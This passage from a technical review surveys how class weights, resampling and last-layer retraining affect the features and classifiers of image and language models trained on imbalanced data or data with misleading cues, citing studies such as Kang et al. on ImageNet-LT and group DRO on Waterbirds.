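Here p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, and N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The usual method sets λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 for each weight, leaving out the case where both are zero, which gives 35 settings. They ran each setting on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. The models made five passes through the smallest dataset (1,000 examples), two through the middle one (52,000) and one through the largest (150,000).

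The usual weights did not give the highest average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights for each combination beat them by an average of 6.55 percent in relative terms. Nine combinations gained less than 5 percent, and six gained more than 10 percent. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on the 52,000-example dataset, where weights of 0.6 on prompts and 0.4 on responses raised the score from 53.2 to 64.0.

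These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect. Chatterjee and colleagues ran each of 35 settings once and chose the best using the same test scores that they report, so some gain would appear even if the weights had no effect. On the largest dataset, Mistral-7B's best setting put no weight on the prompt, so its loss was the usual one multiplied by a constant. The score still rose from 63.7 to 64.7, although the relative weights had not changed.

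The comparison is somewhat fairer after a later stage of training, in which Chatterjee and colleagues trained all the models further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The models that had started from the best instruction-tuning weights kept an average advantage of 2.44 percent.

The weights also changed the probabilities the models gave their training text. Standard instruction tuning made prompts less probable and, except in Mistral-7B, barely changed the probability of responses. With the best weights, prompts became more probable in the Llama and Gemma models. The weights therefore clearly affected predictions after one pass through the largest dataset. Their effect faded in the cats and dogs networks, but that took hundreds of passes and a perfect fit to the training data, so the two results don't conflict. The changes in probability don't show whether the models' features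 changed.

Some methods set a weight for each token from the model's own probabilities, much as focal loss does for each example. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) finds that models already strong at the task do better when the loss concentrates on tokens to which they assign fairly high probability, while weak models do better when it also gives unlikely tokens a large weight. *PriFT* (2026) reports that such weights drift as the model changes, mostly at the start of fine-tuning, and that computing them from the original model works better.

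### Weighting classes in fine-tuned language models

Experiments with class weights in language models are smaller and harder to interpret. In *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026), weighting the loss raised the F1 score for detecting the disease from 0.73 to 0.83 on one dataset. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The unweighted version set both the task weights and the class weights to 1, so the gain may not come from class weights alone.

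Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, fine-tuned language models for three passes to recognize emotions, some of them rare, in about 900 sentences. Using class weights together with artificially generated reviews raised the average F1 score across emotions from 0.39 to 0.59. That result doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra data.

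Class weights can also help when a model judges its own answers. *LaSeR* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve problems and judge whether its solutions were correct. Weighting the rarer outcome more heavily made its judgments less biased towards the common one, while its accuracy on the problems stayed high.

Discarding examples to balance the classes has also worked in language models. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), models fine-tuned on all the data predicted the most common threat level, "low", in over 90 percent of test cases. Fine-tuning on 111 examples of each level improved every model's average F1 score. The balanced data also contained fewer examples in total, and the study did not compare this method with class weights.

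The number of rare examples may matter more than the imbalance ratio. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested six losses on large pretrained models that identify cell types. Across 19 rare types, the gain from replacing plain cross-entropy was larger for types with fewer training examples, with a correlation of −0.77 between the gain and the logarithm of the number of examples. The analysis left out four types that the models identified poorly under every loss. In the image networks of Cao and colleagues, by contrast, weighting from the start did the most damage when the rare classes had only a few images each. Weights may have been safer for the cell models because they started with pretrained features, while the image networks had to learn theirs from scratch.

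## Frozen-feature experiments on rare classes

A researcher can test whether class weights change a network's features by training several networks with different class weights or sampling, freezing each network's features, and fitting a new classifier of the same kind to them. The new classifiers replace the old offsets and directions, so any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the features. Two networks whose features differ only by a rotation get the same result, because the new classifier can rotate too. Cao and colleagues used a version of this test to compare early with late weighting.

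The new classifier is usually linear, so the test measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes in feature space. In most of these experiments, it trains on the same long-tailed data as the network, but with each class sampled equally often.

### Sampling and retraining on ImageNet-LT

The founding study is by Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. Their main dataset was ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed part of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. They varied how often the network saw each class and left the loss unweighted. If class j has n_j images, the probability that the next training image comes from it is

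p_j = n_j^q / Σ_k n_k^q

Setting q to 1 gives every image the same chance of being drawn, as in ordinary unweighted training, while setting it to 0 gives every class the same chance, which is class-balanced sampling. With q = 1/2, the sampler draws from the largest class 16 times as often as from the smallest, compared with 256 times under ordinary sampling. A fourth scheme moves gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling during training.

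Kang and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer image network, for 90 passes with each scheme. To retrain a classifier, they froze the features, reset the final layer to random values and trained it for 10 passes with class-balanced sampling. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, with classes grouped by number of training images.

| Training | All classes | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images |
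|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 44.4% | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 45.1% | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% |
| Square-root sampling | 46.8% | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| Gradual change to class-balanced | 47.2% | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary sampling, retrained classifier | 49.5% | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary sampling, rescaled classifier | 49.4% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% |

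The features from ordinary sampling supported a higher accuracy than any of the jointly trained networks reached, although the first four rows alone would suggest that balanced sampling is the better way to train. When Kang and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the features from all four schemes, ordinary sampling again gave the best overall accuracy.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in their survey of the field, *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*. After retraining, features from ordinary sampling reached 49.9 percent, square-root sampling 49.3 percent, the gradual scheme 48.4 percent and class-balanced sampling 44.9 percent. On the rarest classes, ordinary sampling reached 26.7 percent and class-balanced sampling 14.9 percent, so class-balanced sampling produced the worst features for the classes it is meant to help.

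One possible reason is that class-balanced sampling lets the network memorize the rare images and make little use of the common ones, which could have taught it features that rare classes share. ImageNet-LT has about 116,000 training images, so if one pass means that many draws, each class gets about 116 draws per pass. Over 90 passes, the network sees each image of a five-image class about 2,100 times and each image of the largest class about 8 times.

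The difference persisted with longer training. With 200 passes, accuracy after retraining rose to 50.3 percent for ordinary sampling and fell to 43.0 percent for class-balanced sampling. In the linear theory, repeating an example has no lasting effect, but the theory assumes fixed features and no weight decay, and neither condition held here.

### Letting the features move, and rescaling the classifier

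If the balanced second stage helps only the classifier, retraining the rest of the network too should bring no benefit. Kang and colleagues tested this by starting from the ordinary features and retraining different parts of the network. Retraining everything gave an accuracy of 46.3 percent at the standard learning rate and 48.8 percent at a tenth of that rate. Retraining the classifier and the last block of layers gave 48.9 percent, and retraining only the classifier gave 49.5 percent. On the rarest classes, retraining everything at the lower rate gave 22.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent when the features stayed frozen.

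The rescaled classifier needs no second stage of training. After ordinary training, the classes with more images had longer classifier vectors, and a longer vector wins a larger region of feature space. Retraining with class-balanced sampling made the lengths nearly equal. Kang and colleagues therefore tried shortening the vectors directly, replacing each θ_j with

θ_j / ‖θ_j‖^τ

With τ = 0 nothing changes, and with τ = 1 all the vectors have the same length. The best value on ImageNet-LT was 0.7, whether it was chosen on validation or training images. The method leaves the features and the vectors' directions unchanged. It also drops the offsets, which had a negligible effect. It raised overall accuracy from 44.4 to 49.4 percent, almost as much as retraining did, and accuracy on the rarest classes from 7.7 to 30.7 percent. The unweighted network had therefore already learned usable directions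 for many of the rare classes, but the unequal vector lengths lowered its accuracy on them.

This fits the theory of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, in which imbalance makes the classifier vectors of large classes longer while the features of small classes stay well separated. However, Kang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The remedy may not work with Adam, which did not give larger classes longer vectors in Menon and colleagues' tests.

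Rescaling also raised accuracy on two other datasets, from 65.8 to 69.3 percent on iNaturalist 2018 with a ResNet-50 and from 30.2 to 37.9 percent on Places-LT, a long-tailed collection of scene photographs.

### Weighted losses

Results for sampling may not hold for weights, because weights don't change how often the network sees each image. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) tested both in *BBN*. They trained ResNet-32 networks on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, using plain cross-entropy, inverse-frequency weights or class-balanced sampling. They then froze each network's features and trained new classifiers on them in each of the same three ways, which gave nine combinations.

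Features from plain cross-entropy training gave the lowest error with every method of training the new classifier. In one comparison that kept the classifier training the same, the error was 58.6 percent with features from plain training, 63.2 percent with features from weighted training and 63.7 percent with features from balanced sampling. Weighting raised the error nearly as much as sampling did, even though the weighted network saw every image equally often, so repeated viewing of the rare images can't be the whole explanation. The weights also reduce how much the common images count, which may matter more.

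The order was reversed for the classifier, with weighting and balanced sampling both working better than plain training on any given set of features. The best of the nine combinations used features from plain training and a class-balanced classifier. Weights can therefore raise a network's accuracy while making its features worse. Wang, Tong and colleagues found such a gain in accuracy at the same imbalance ratio.

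To check whether the features suited only the classes they were trained on, Zhou and colleagues also used the CIFAR-100 features to classify long-tailed CIFAR-10 images. The features from plain training again worked best, both in this test and when the team trained features on iNaturalist 2017 and tested them on the 2017 and 2018 versions. In CIFAR-10 networks, weighted training also left each class's features more spread out around their mean, especially for the common classes.

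Zhou and colleagues' own method uses a network with two branches that share all layers except the last block. One branch trains with ordinary sampling, and the other samples rare classes even more often than class-balanced sampling does. The second branch's features had an error of 61.1 percent, lower than in the networks that used weights or balanced sampling throughout. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sharing layers with the ordinary branch protected these features from damage.

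Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil is the Classifier*, ran the same kind of nine-way comparison on relation classification, the task of identifying how two marked names in a sentence are related, for example as employer and employee. They built FewRel-LT, a dataset with 50 relations, 500 training sentences for the most common relation and an imbalance ratio of 100. They trained BERT with ordinary sampling, class-balanced sampling or a reweighted loss, froze its features, and then trained new classifiers on those features with each of the same three methods.

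The pattern matched the image results. Features from ordinary training gave the highest F1 score however the classifier was trained, and the balanced classifiers did better than the ordinary one on every set of features. Yu and colleagues describe the drop in performance from resampled features as slight.

They also compared complete models, including one with the rescaled classifier of Kang and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores on FewRel-LT and on TACRED, a larger dataset with 42 relations.

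| Method | FewRel-LT | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1 | 65.2 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| Reweighted loss | 71.7 | 65.9 |
| Rescaled classifier | 72.9 | 67.3 |

On FewRel-LT, reweighting the loss scored 1.6 points higher than ordinary training, and rescaling the classifier scored 2.8 points higher. Yu and colleagues give one score per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the model that corrected only the classifier scored highest of these four on both datasets.

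### Losses that adjust the logits

The damage may be specific to inverse-frequency weights and balanced sampling. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-LT for 200 passes each and compared the features from four losses: plain cross-entropy, focal loss, balanced softmax and equalization loss. Equalization loss reduces how much examples of common classes push down the scores of rare ones.

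| Loss used for the features | Trained jointly, all classes | Retrained, all classes | Trained jointly, rarest classes | Retrained, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.8% | 50.2% | 12.6% | 25.5% |
| Focal loss | 47.2% | 50.7% | 13.1% | 26.9% |
| Equalization loss | 48.0% | 50.6% | 17.2% | 27.1% |
| Balanced softmax | 51.2% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 26.2% |

Before their classifiers were retrained, the four networks differed by up to 4.4 points overall and 19.5 points on the rarest classes. After the same kind of retraining, the differences fell to 0.5 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the losses produce features of similar quality. Nearly all of balanced softmax's advantage over cross-entropy was in the final layer. The experiment also provides the missing frozen-feature test of focal loss on imbalanced data, in which the focal factor made little difference.

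The comparison did not include inverse-frequency weights among its four losses, so it can't confirm the damage that Zhou and colleagues found. The results may differ because balanced softmax adds a constant to each logit, which the network's final layer can mostly absorb, whereas a large class weight keeps multiplying the gradient in every layer for as long as the network makes errors.

Retraining slightly lowered the accuracy of the balanced-softmax network, which suggests that its classifier needed no further correction. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained networks with balanced softmax, froze the features, and continued training the classifier on batches that gave every class equal exposure. Accuracy on the rare classes rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points in all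 eight combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio. The table shows averages over three runs, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7% → 77.8% | 88.8% → 87.3% | 64.3% → 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.7% → 41.1% | 61.9% → 57.2% | 19.9% → 25.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 51.0% → 49.4% | 63.6% → 54.5% | 38.2% → 45.1% |
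| Places-LT | 27.6% → 28.4% | 36.8% → 26.2% | 18.6% → 28.4% |

Terven and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that the first classifier was still biased towards common classes. But their second stage corrects for class size twice, because it combines balanced batches with a loss that still contains the logarithm of each class's share, π_y. On the original data, the ideal logits under balanced softmax are log q_y − log π_y, apart from a constant. Balanced batches make the ideal probabilities proportional to q_y / π_y, so the same loss now leads to

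z_y = log q_y − 2 log π_y

On ImageNet-LT, the second correction favours the smallest class over the largest by another log 256, or about 5.5 in logits. The classifier in these experiments has no bias terms, so it can only approximate this shift by changing the directions of its weight vectors.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with balanced softmax, then corrected for class imbalance again by applying logit adjustment at prediction time, which changes only the offsets. Accuracy rose from 32.1 to 48.5 percent on the rarest classes but fell from 62.4 to 47.2 percent on the common classes and from 51.2 to 46.6 percent overall. Much of the rare-class gain that Terven and colleagues report could therefore have come at the expense of common classes. They acknowledge that they did not test other losses in the second stage. The overall improvements on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain this way,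 so retraining may also have found better directions there.

### Cases where balancing improved the features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, found that class-balanced sampling can produce better features. It raised accuracy from 65.8 to 90.8 percent on a long-tailed version of the MNIST digits with an imbalance ratio of 100, and from 45.6 to 80.5 percent on a similar version of Fashion-MNIST. The ordinary network misclassified every test image from the rarest classes in both cases. Balanced sampling throughout training also beat a classifier retrained on ordinary features by a large margin. Both methods balance the classifier, so Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-LT, the classifier retrained on ordinary features did better, as in the earlier studies.

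Their explanation is that images such as photographs contain irrelevant details, and that repeating a few rare images teaches the network those details. The digits and clothes have plain backgrounds, so repetition does less harm. To test this, they coloured the digits, giving each image from the five common classes one of ten colours at random and each rare class a single colour of its own. Balanced sampling then did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare classes. However, the coloured version also had a quarter of its labels flipped, which may have contributed to the result, because repetition can also make a network memorize wrong labels.

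The setup of the digit and clothing experiments offers two further explanations. Shi and colleagues gave the networks only two features so that they could plot them, but ten classes need at least nine features for the symmetric arrangement. With too few features, the training signal determines which classes get room. The networks also trained for only eight passes, and under the unconstrained features model, an unweighted network learns to separate rare classes last. In theory, weights should matter both when capacity is limited and when training stops early.

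Other researchers have improved features by changing the training objective. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart, but class imbalance affects this method too. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) shows theoretically that the standard version does not reach the symmetric arrangement on long-tailed data, and proposes a balanced loss that can. *Subclass-balancing Contrastive Learning for Long-tailed Recognition* (2023) describes an earlier remedy that compares every image with the same number of images from its own class, regardless of class size.

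Lin and Yuan (2025), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, also add a small, fixed number of same-class images to each comparison and argue that their objective reduces the distances between features within a class. They then fine-tune the features on balanced subsets of the data, so the final model's accuracy reflects more than the contrastive stage.

Pretraining without labels gives clearer evidence that better features are possible. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, starting from a network pretrained this way raised ImageNet-LT accuracy after classifier retraining from 50.3 to 53.3 percent. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on common classes and 2.3 on the rarest, so the pretraining improved the features for both without shifting priority towards rare classes the way a class weight is meant to.

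### What refitting can miss

When a class has only five images, the new classifier must learn a direction from five points, often in a space of 2,048 features. Low accuracy after retraining can therefore mean that the features lack the necessary information, or that five images are too few to find it. *Distribution Alignment* (2021) separated these possibilities by keeping the features learned from long-tailed data and refitting the classifier on the full, balanced ImageNet data. The refitted classifier was much more accurate than one produced by ordinary two-stage training. Such a refit is a better test of the features, but a developer with a truly rare class does not have the data for it.

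The few rare images cause a second problem when the network has already trained on them. If it has memorized them, their features may lie close together while those of new images from the same class lie elsewhere. The new classifier then learns where the memorized images' features are. For practical purposes this is a fault in the features, but training the classifier on held-out images might recover some of the lost accuracy.

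The choice of refitting method can matter more than the choice of loss. In the comparison of four losses, accuracy on the rarest classes varied by 1.6 points between losses when Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier. When they instead assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, accuracy with the cross-entropy features rose by 2.6 points, from 25.5 to 28.1 percent. Terven and colleagues added artificial training points near the boundaries, which lowered rare-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.1 to 20.7 percent with the same frozen features. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2024) describes the reverse problem, in which studies of retraining methods often used different networks to produce the features, and compares the methods on one shared set of features.

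A linear classifier could also miss information that a more flexible one would use. Kang and colleagues tried deeper classifiers on their frozen ImageNet-LT features, and accuracy fell from 49.4 percent to 48.0 percent with two layers and 47.7 percent with three. They take this as a sign that the features were already good enough for a linear classifier, but overfitting to the few images of rare classes would also lower accuracy.

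Pretrained networks make it harder to detect damage from weighting. BERT had learned from large amounts of text before Yu and colleagues applied any weights, and the Places-LT networks of Kang and colleagues started from features trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so the weights or sampling could only modify existing features. The CIFAR and ImageNet-LT networks learned their features from imbalanced data, which makes them better evidence about training from scratch but weaker evidence about the fine-tuning that many developers now do.

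All these experiments emphasize classes because they are rare, so they don't test the effect of unequal costs alone. If a hospital had 50,000 X-rays with pneumonia and 50,000 without, weighting pneumonia 99 to 1 would not force the network to rely on a handful of images, but it would still make the healthy X-rays count for little. Frozen-feature tests on balanced data with unequal weights would show whether that alone harms the features.

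## Frozen-feature experiments on rare groups and misleading cues

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens in the X-rays, which differ between hospitals, instead of signs of disease. Weighting pneumonia more heavily would not correct this, because it also raises the weight of the many X-rays in which the token predicts the correct label. Researchers instead weight groups, each defined by a class and a value of the misleading cue. They judge the network by its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy.

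### Waterbirds and training for the worst group

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. About 95 percent of the training birds have the matching background. The table gives the size of each group and the inverse-frequency weight of each of its images, relative to an image in the largest group.

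| Group | Training images | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 19 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 62 |

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned without weights fit all these images. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 percent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 percent.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

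minimize max_g L_g

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it samples a group and raises that group's weight, with a larger increase when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and multiplies the gradient by the sampled group's weight. Group DRO is therefore a weighting scheme whose weights change during training, and Zhai and colleagues' theory predicts that such schemes make little difference once a network fits its data. If the loss is near zero on every group, the largest group loss is also near zero, so there is almost nothing left to reduce.

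Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA (where the smallest group is blond men) and on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a language model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
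| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Unweighted, strong weight decay | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Unweighted, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds, where it gained 17 points even though the network fit its training data perfectly. Large gains on all three tasks required stopping early or, for the image networks, raising weight decay to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength. With strong weight decay, neither the unweighted network nor the group DRO network could fit all the Waterbirds training images. The unweighted network classified 35.7 percent of its worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5 percent for group DRO.

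Fixed inverse-frequency weights, applied by sampling each group equally often, did nearly as well as group DRO on the image tasks when both were tuned in the same way. They reached 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 percent for group DRO. On MultiNLI they reached 64.8 percent, slightly below unweighted training, apparently because the rare groups got too much weight and the others too little.

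### Why weights can fail in larger networks

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) kept the inverse-frequency group weights and varied model size in a follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. Networks wide enough to fit all the training images had worst-group errors above 60 percent, although their average error was lower.

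Their explanation is that large models tend toward the solution that requires them to memorize the fewest examples. Suppose that a model using only the birds' appearance would misclassify 10 percent of the Waterbirds training images. It would have to memorize those images, about 480 in all, while a model that relied on the background would have to memorize only the 240 images of birds on the wrong background. A large model would therefore tend to rely on the background. Weighting those 240 images more heavily doesn't change how many images either model would have to memorize.

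Discarding images does change how many a model has to memorize. With 56 images left in each group, a model that relied on the backgrounds would have to memorize 112 images, and one that relied on the birds only about 22. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a similarly balanced subset of CelebA, which held only 3.4 percent of the data. The network's worst-group error was 15.1 percent, 10 points lower than that of the best weighted network.

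They proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier with one feature for the true class, one for the misleading cue, and many noise features that the classifier can use to memorize individual examples. If the cue is precise enough and at most one example in 2,001 contradicts it, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise features, a weighted classifier can keep this error below one quarter.

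In their Waterbirds experiment, they expanded fixed features from a pretrained network with random projections and trained only a linear classifier on them. The worst-group error rose from 26.6 percent with 90 projections to at least 42.4 percent once the classifier could fit all its data. So group weights can fail because of the final layer alone, even when the features are fixed.

### Retraining only the last layer

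Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether unweighted networks had learned to recognize the birds despite relying on the background. They first replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Their network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on the ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on the grey ones, close to the 94.7 percent of a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

They then froze the features and fitted a new last layer to held-out images. They kept every image from the smallest group, discarded images from the other groups until all the groups were the same size, and used a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. They repeated the fit ten times with different random subsets and averaged the results. The table includes CivilComments, a set of online comments where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a misleading cue for toxicity.

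| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Worst-group accuracy after retraining was within about 3 points of published group DRO results on all four datasets. Retraining has some advantage in this comparison, because it fits the last layer to held-out data that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

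Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from the CelebA training data, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7 percent. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set that included the removed images raised it to 89.0 percent, so the network had learned features useful for the rare groups without training on them. When the network had already trained on those images, the same procedure reached only 80.7 percent. Last-layer retraining therefore works better on images that were not used to train the features.

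The method of balancing the retraining set also mattered. With held-out CelebA images, discarding images to balance the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.3 percent, while sampling the groups equally often gave 67.7 percent. The two versions also used different fitting procedures, but the penalty used with discarding explains little of the gap, since discarding without it still gave 86.0 percent.

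Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that retraining helps because neural collapse affects training examples but not held-out ones. But the features had not collapsed after the usual number of training passes on any of four datasets. Retraining greatly improved on ordinary training when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but brought no improvement when the balance was the same. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the better group balance rather than from refitting the last layer.

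### Does weighted training improve the features?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same retraining to networks trained without weights, with class weights, with group weights and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8 to 91.1 percent after retraining for networks trained without weights, and went from 90.6 to 90.0 percent for those trained with group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no weighted method beat unweighted training by more than 1 to 2 points after last-layer retraining.

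Retraining the last layer also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the held-out data were more recent than the training data. Group DRO had evidently already found a nearly optimal last layer. Early stopping and weight decay, which are often used with weighting, also acted on the last layer. Networks trained too long with group weights recovered after retraining, so early stopping had mostly protected the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

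The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 image networks and found that, on three of four datasets, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. ConvNeXt, a large modern network, reached 97.2 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after unweighted training and a new last layer.

The exception was a set of chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain. A network that relies on the drain may miss untreated patients. Retraining often brought no improvement, which suggests that these networks already used their features well. The training data had no labels for the drain, so the experiments on this task compared only class weights and unweighted training.

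Pretraining again limits what an experiment can reveal about weighting, especially on Waterbirds. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2 percent when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning raised this to 92.9 percent. Most of the useful features therefore came from ImageNet. CelebA is a stronger test, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 73.1 percent there with ImageNet features alone. But the comparison of weighting methods used only pretrained networks, which may explain why it found so little effect in either direction.

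### How to weight a last layer

A developer who retrains only the last layer still has to choose its weights. *Thumb on the Scale* derives the weight that gives two classes equal error rates, for a linear classifier with the squared loss. The features of each class form a round cloud of points, and the two clouds differ only in their centres. With n_c common examples, n_r rare examples and d features, the formula simplifies to

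w = (n_c − d/2) / (n_r − d/2)

Inverse-frequency weighting is the special case in which the number of features, d, is negligible. With 900 common and 100 rare examples, it gives a weight of 9, while the formula gives 9.9 with 20 features, 17 with 100 and 81 with 180.

The correction arises because a classifier with many coefficients partly memorizes its training examples. A partly memorized example has little error left, so it influences the boundary less. At the balanced weight, each class loses the influence of d/2 examples, which is a much larger share of a class of 100 than of a class of 900. Once d reaches twice the number of rare examples, the rare class has the higher error rate at every weight.

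The next table applies the equations in *Thumb on the Scale* to a case with one rare example in five, one feature for every five examples, and class centres four standard deviations apart.

| Method | Rare-class error | Common-class error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weight (4) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Corrected weight (7) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding common examples | 9.1% | 9.1% |

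Weighting without the correction gives most of the benefit. The correction makes the errors equal but hardly helps the rare class here, because the heavier weight also makes the classifier noisier. Discarding examples does much worse than weighting, the reverse of what happened in large networks. These data are not separable, so the weights keep their effect, and discarding examples only loses information.

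In real networks, the number of features overstates d because most features barely vary or vary together. *Thumb on the Scale* therefore counts only the directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variation. For a ResNet-34 that classifies hair in CelebA as straight or not, three directions were enough. With 1,000 retraining images the correction is negligible, but with 20 the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight balanced the errors better. For deer and horses from CIFAR-10, with nine directions and 20 images, the formula has no solution, and the two error rates remained unequal at every weight up to 60. The 99 percent cut-off is a rule of thumb, and the tests balanced classes rather than groups.

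### When the needed feature is weak or missing

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9 percent, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9 percent. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few for a network to learn to recognize the birds from scratch. On the much larger CelebA dataset, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0 percent.

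A very simple and reliable cue can also keep a network from learning the harder feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network that quickly learns the misleading feature and barely learns the real one. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment that paired each CIFAR image with a handwritten digit that perfectly predicted the class. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.2 to 68.1 percent, well short of the 87.8 percent of a network trained without the cue. The network mainly failed at fine distinctions, since it could still tell vehicles from animals 96.8 percent of the time.

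Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training images had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3 to 77.7 percent. A shift in the decision boundary that classifies more lesions as malignant could explain much of both changes, so the accuracies alone don't prove that the features were poor.

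Le and colleagues' heat maps are more direct evidence. Some of the final features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a feature but can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that heat maps may be inaccurate.

Training the whole network on different images can change more than retraining the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with misleading textures, which raised the figure to 34.0 percent. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4 percent.

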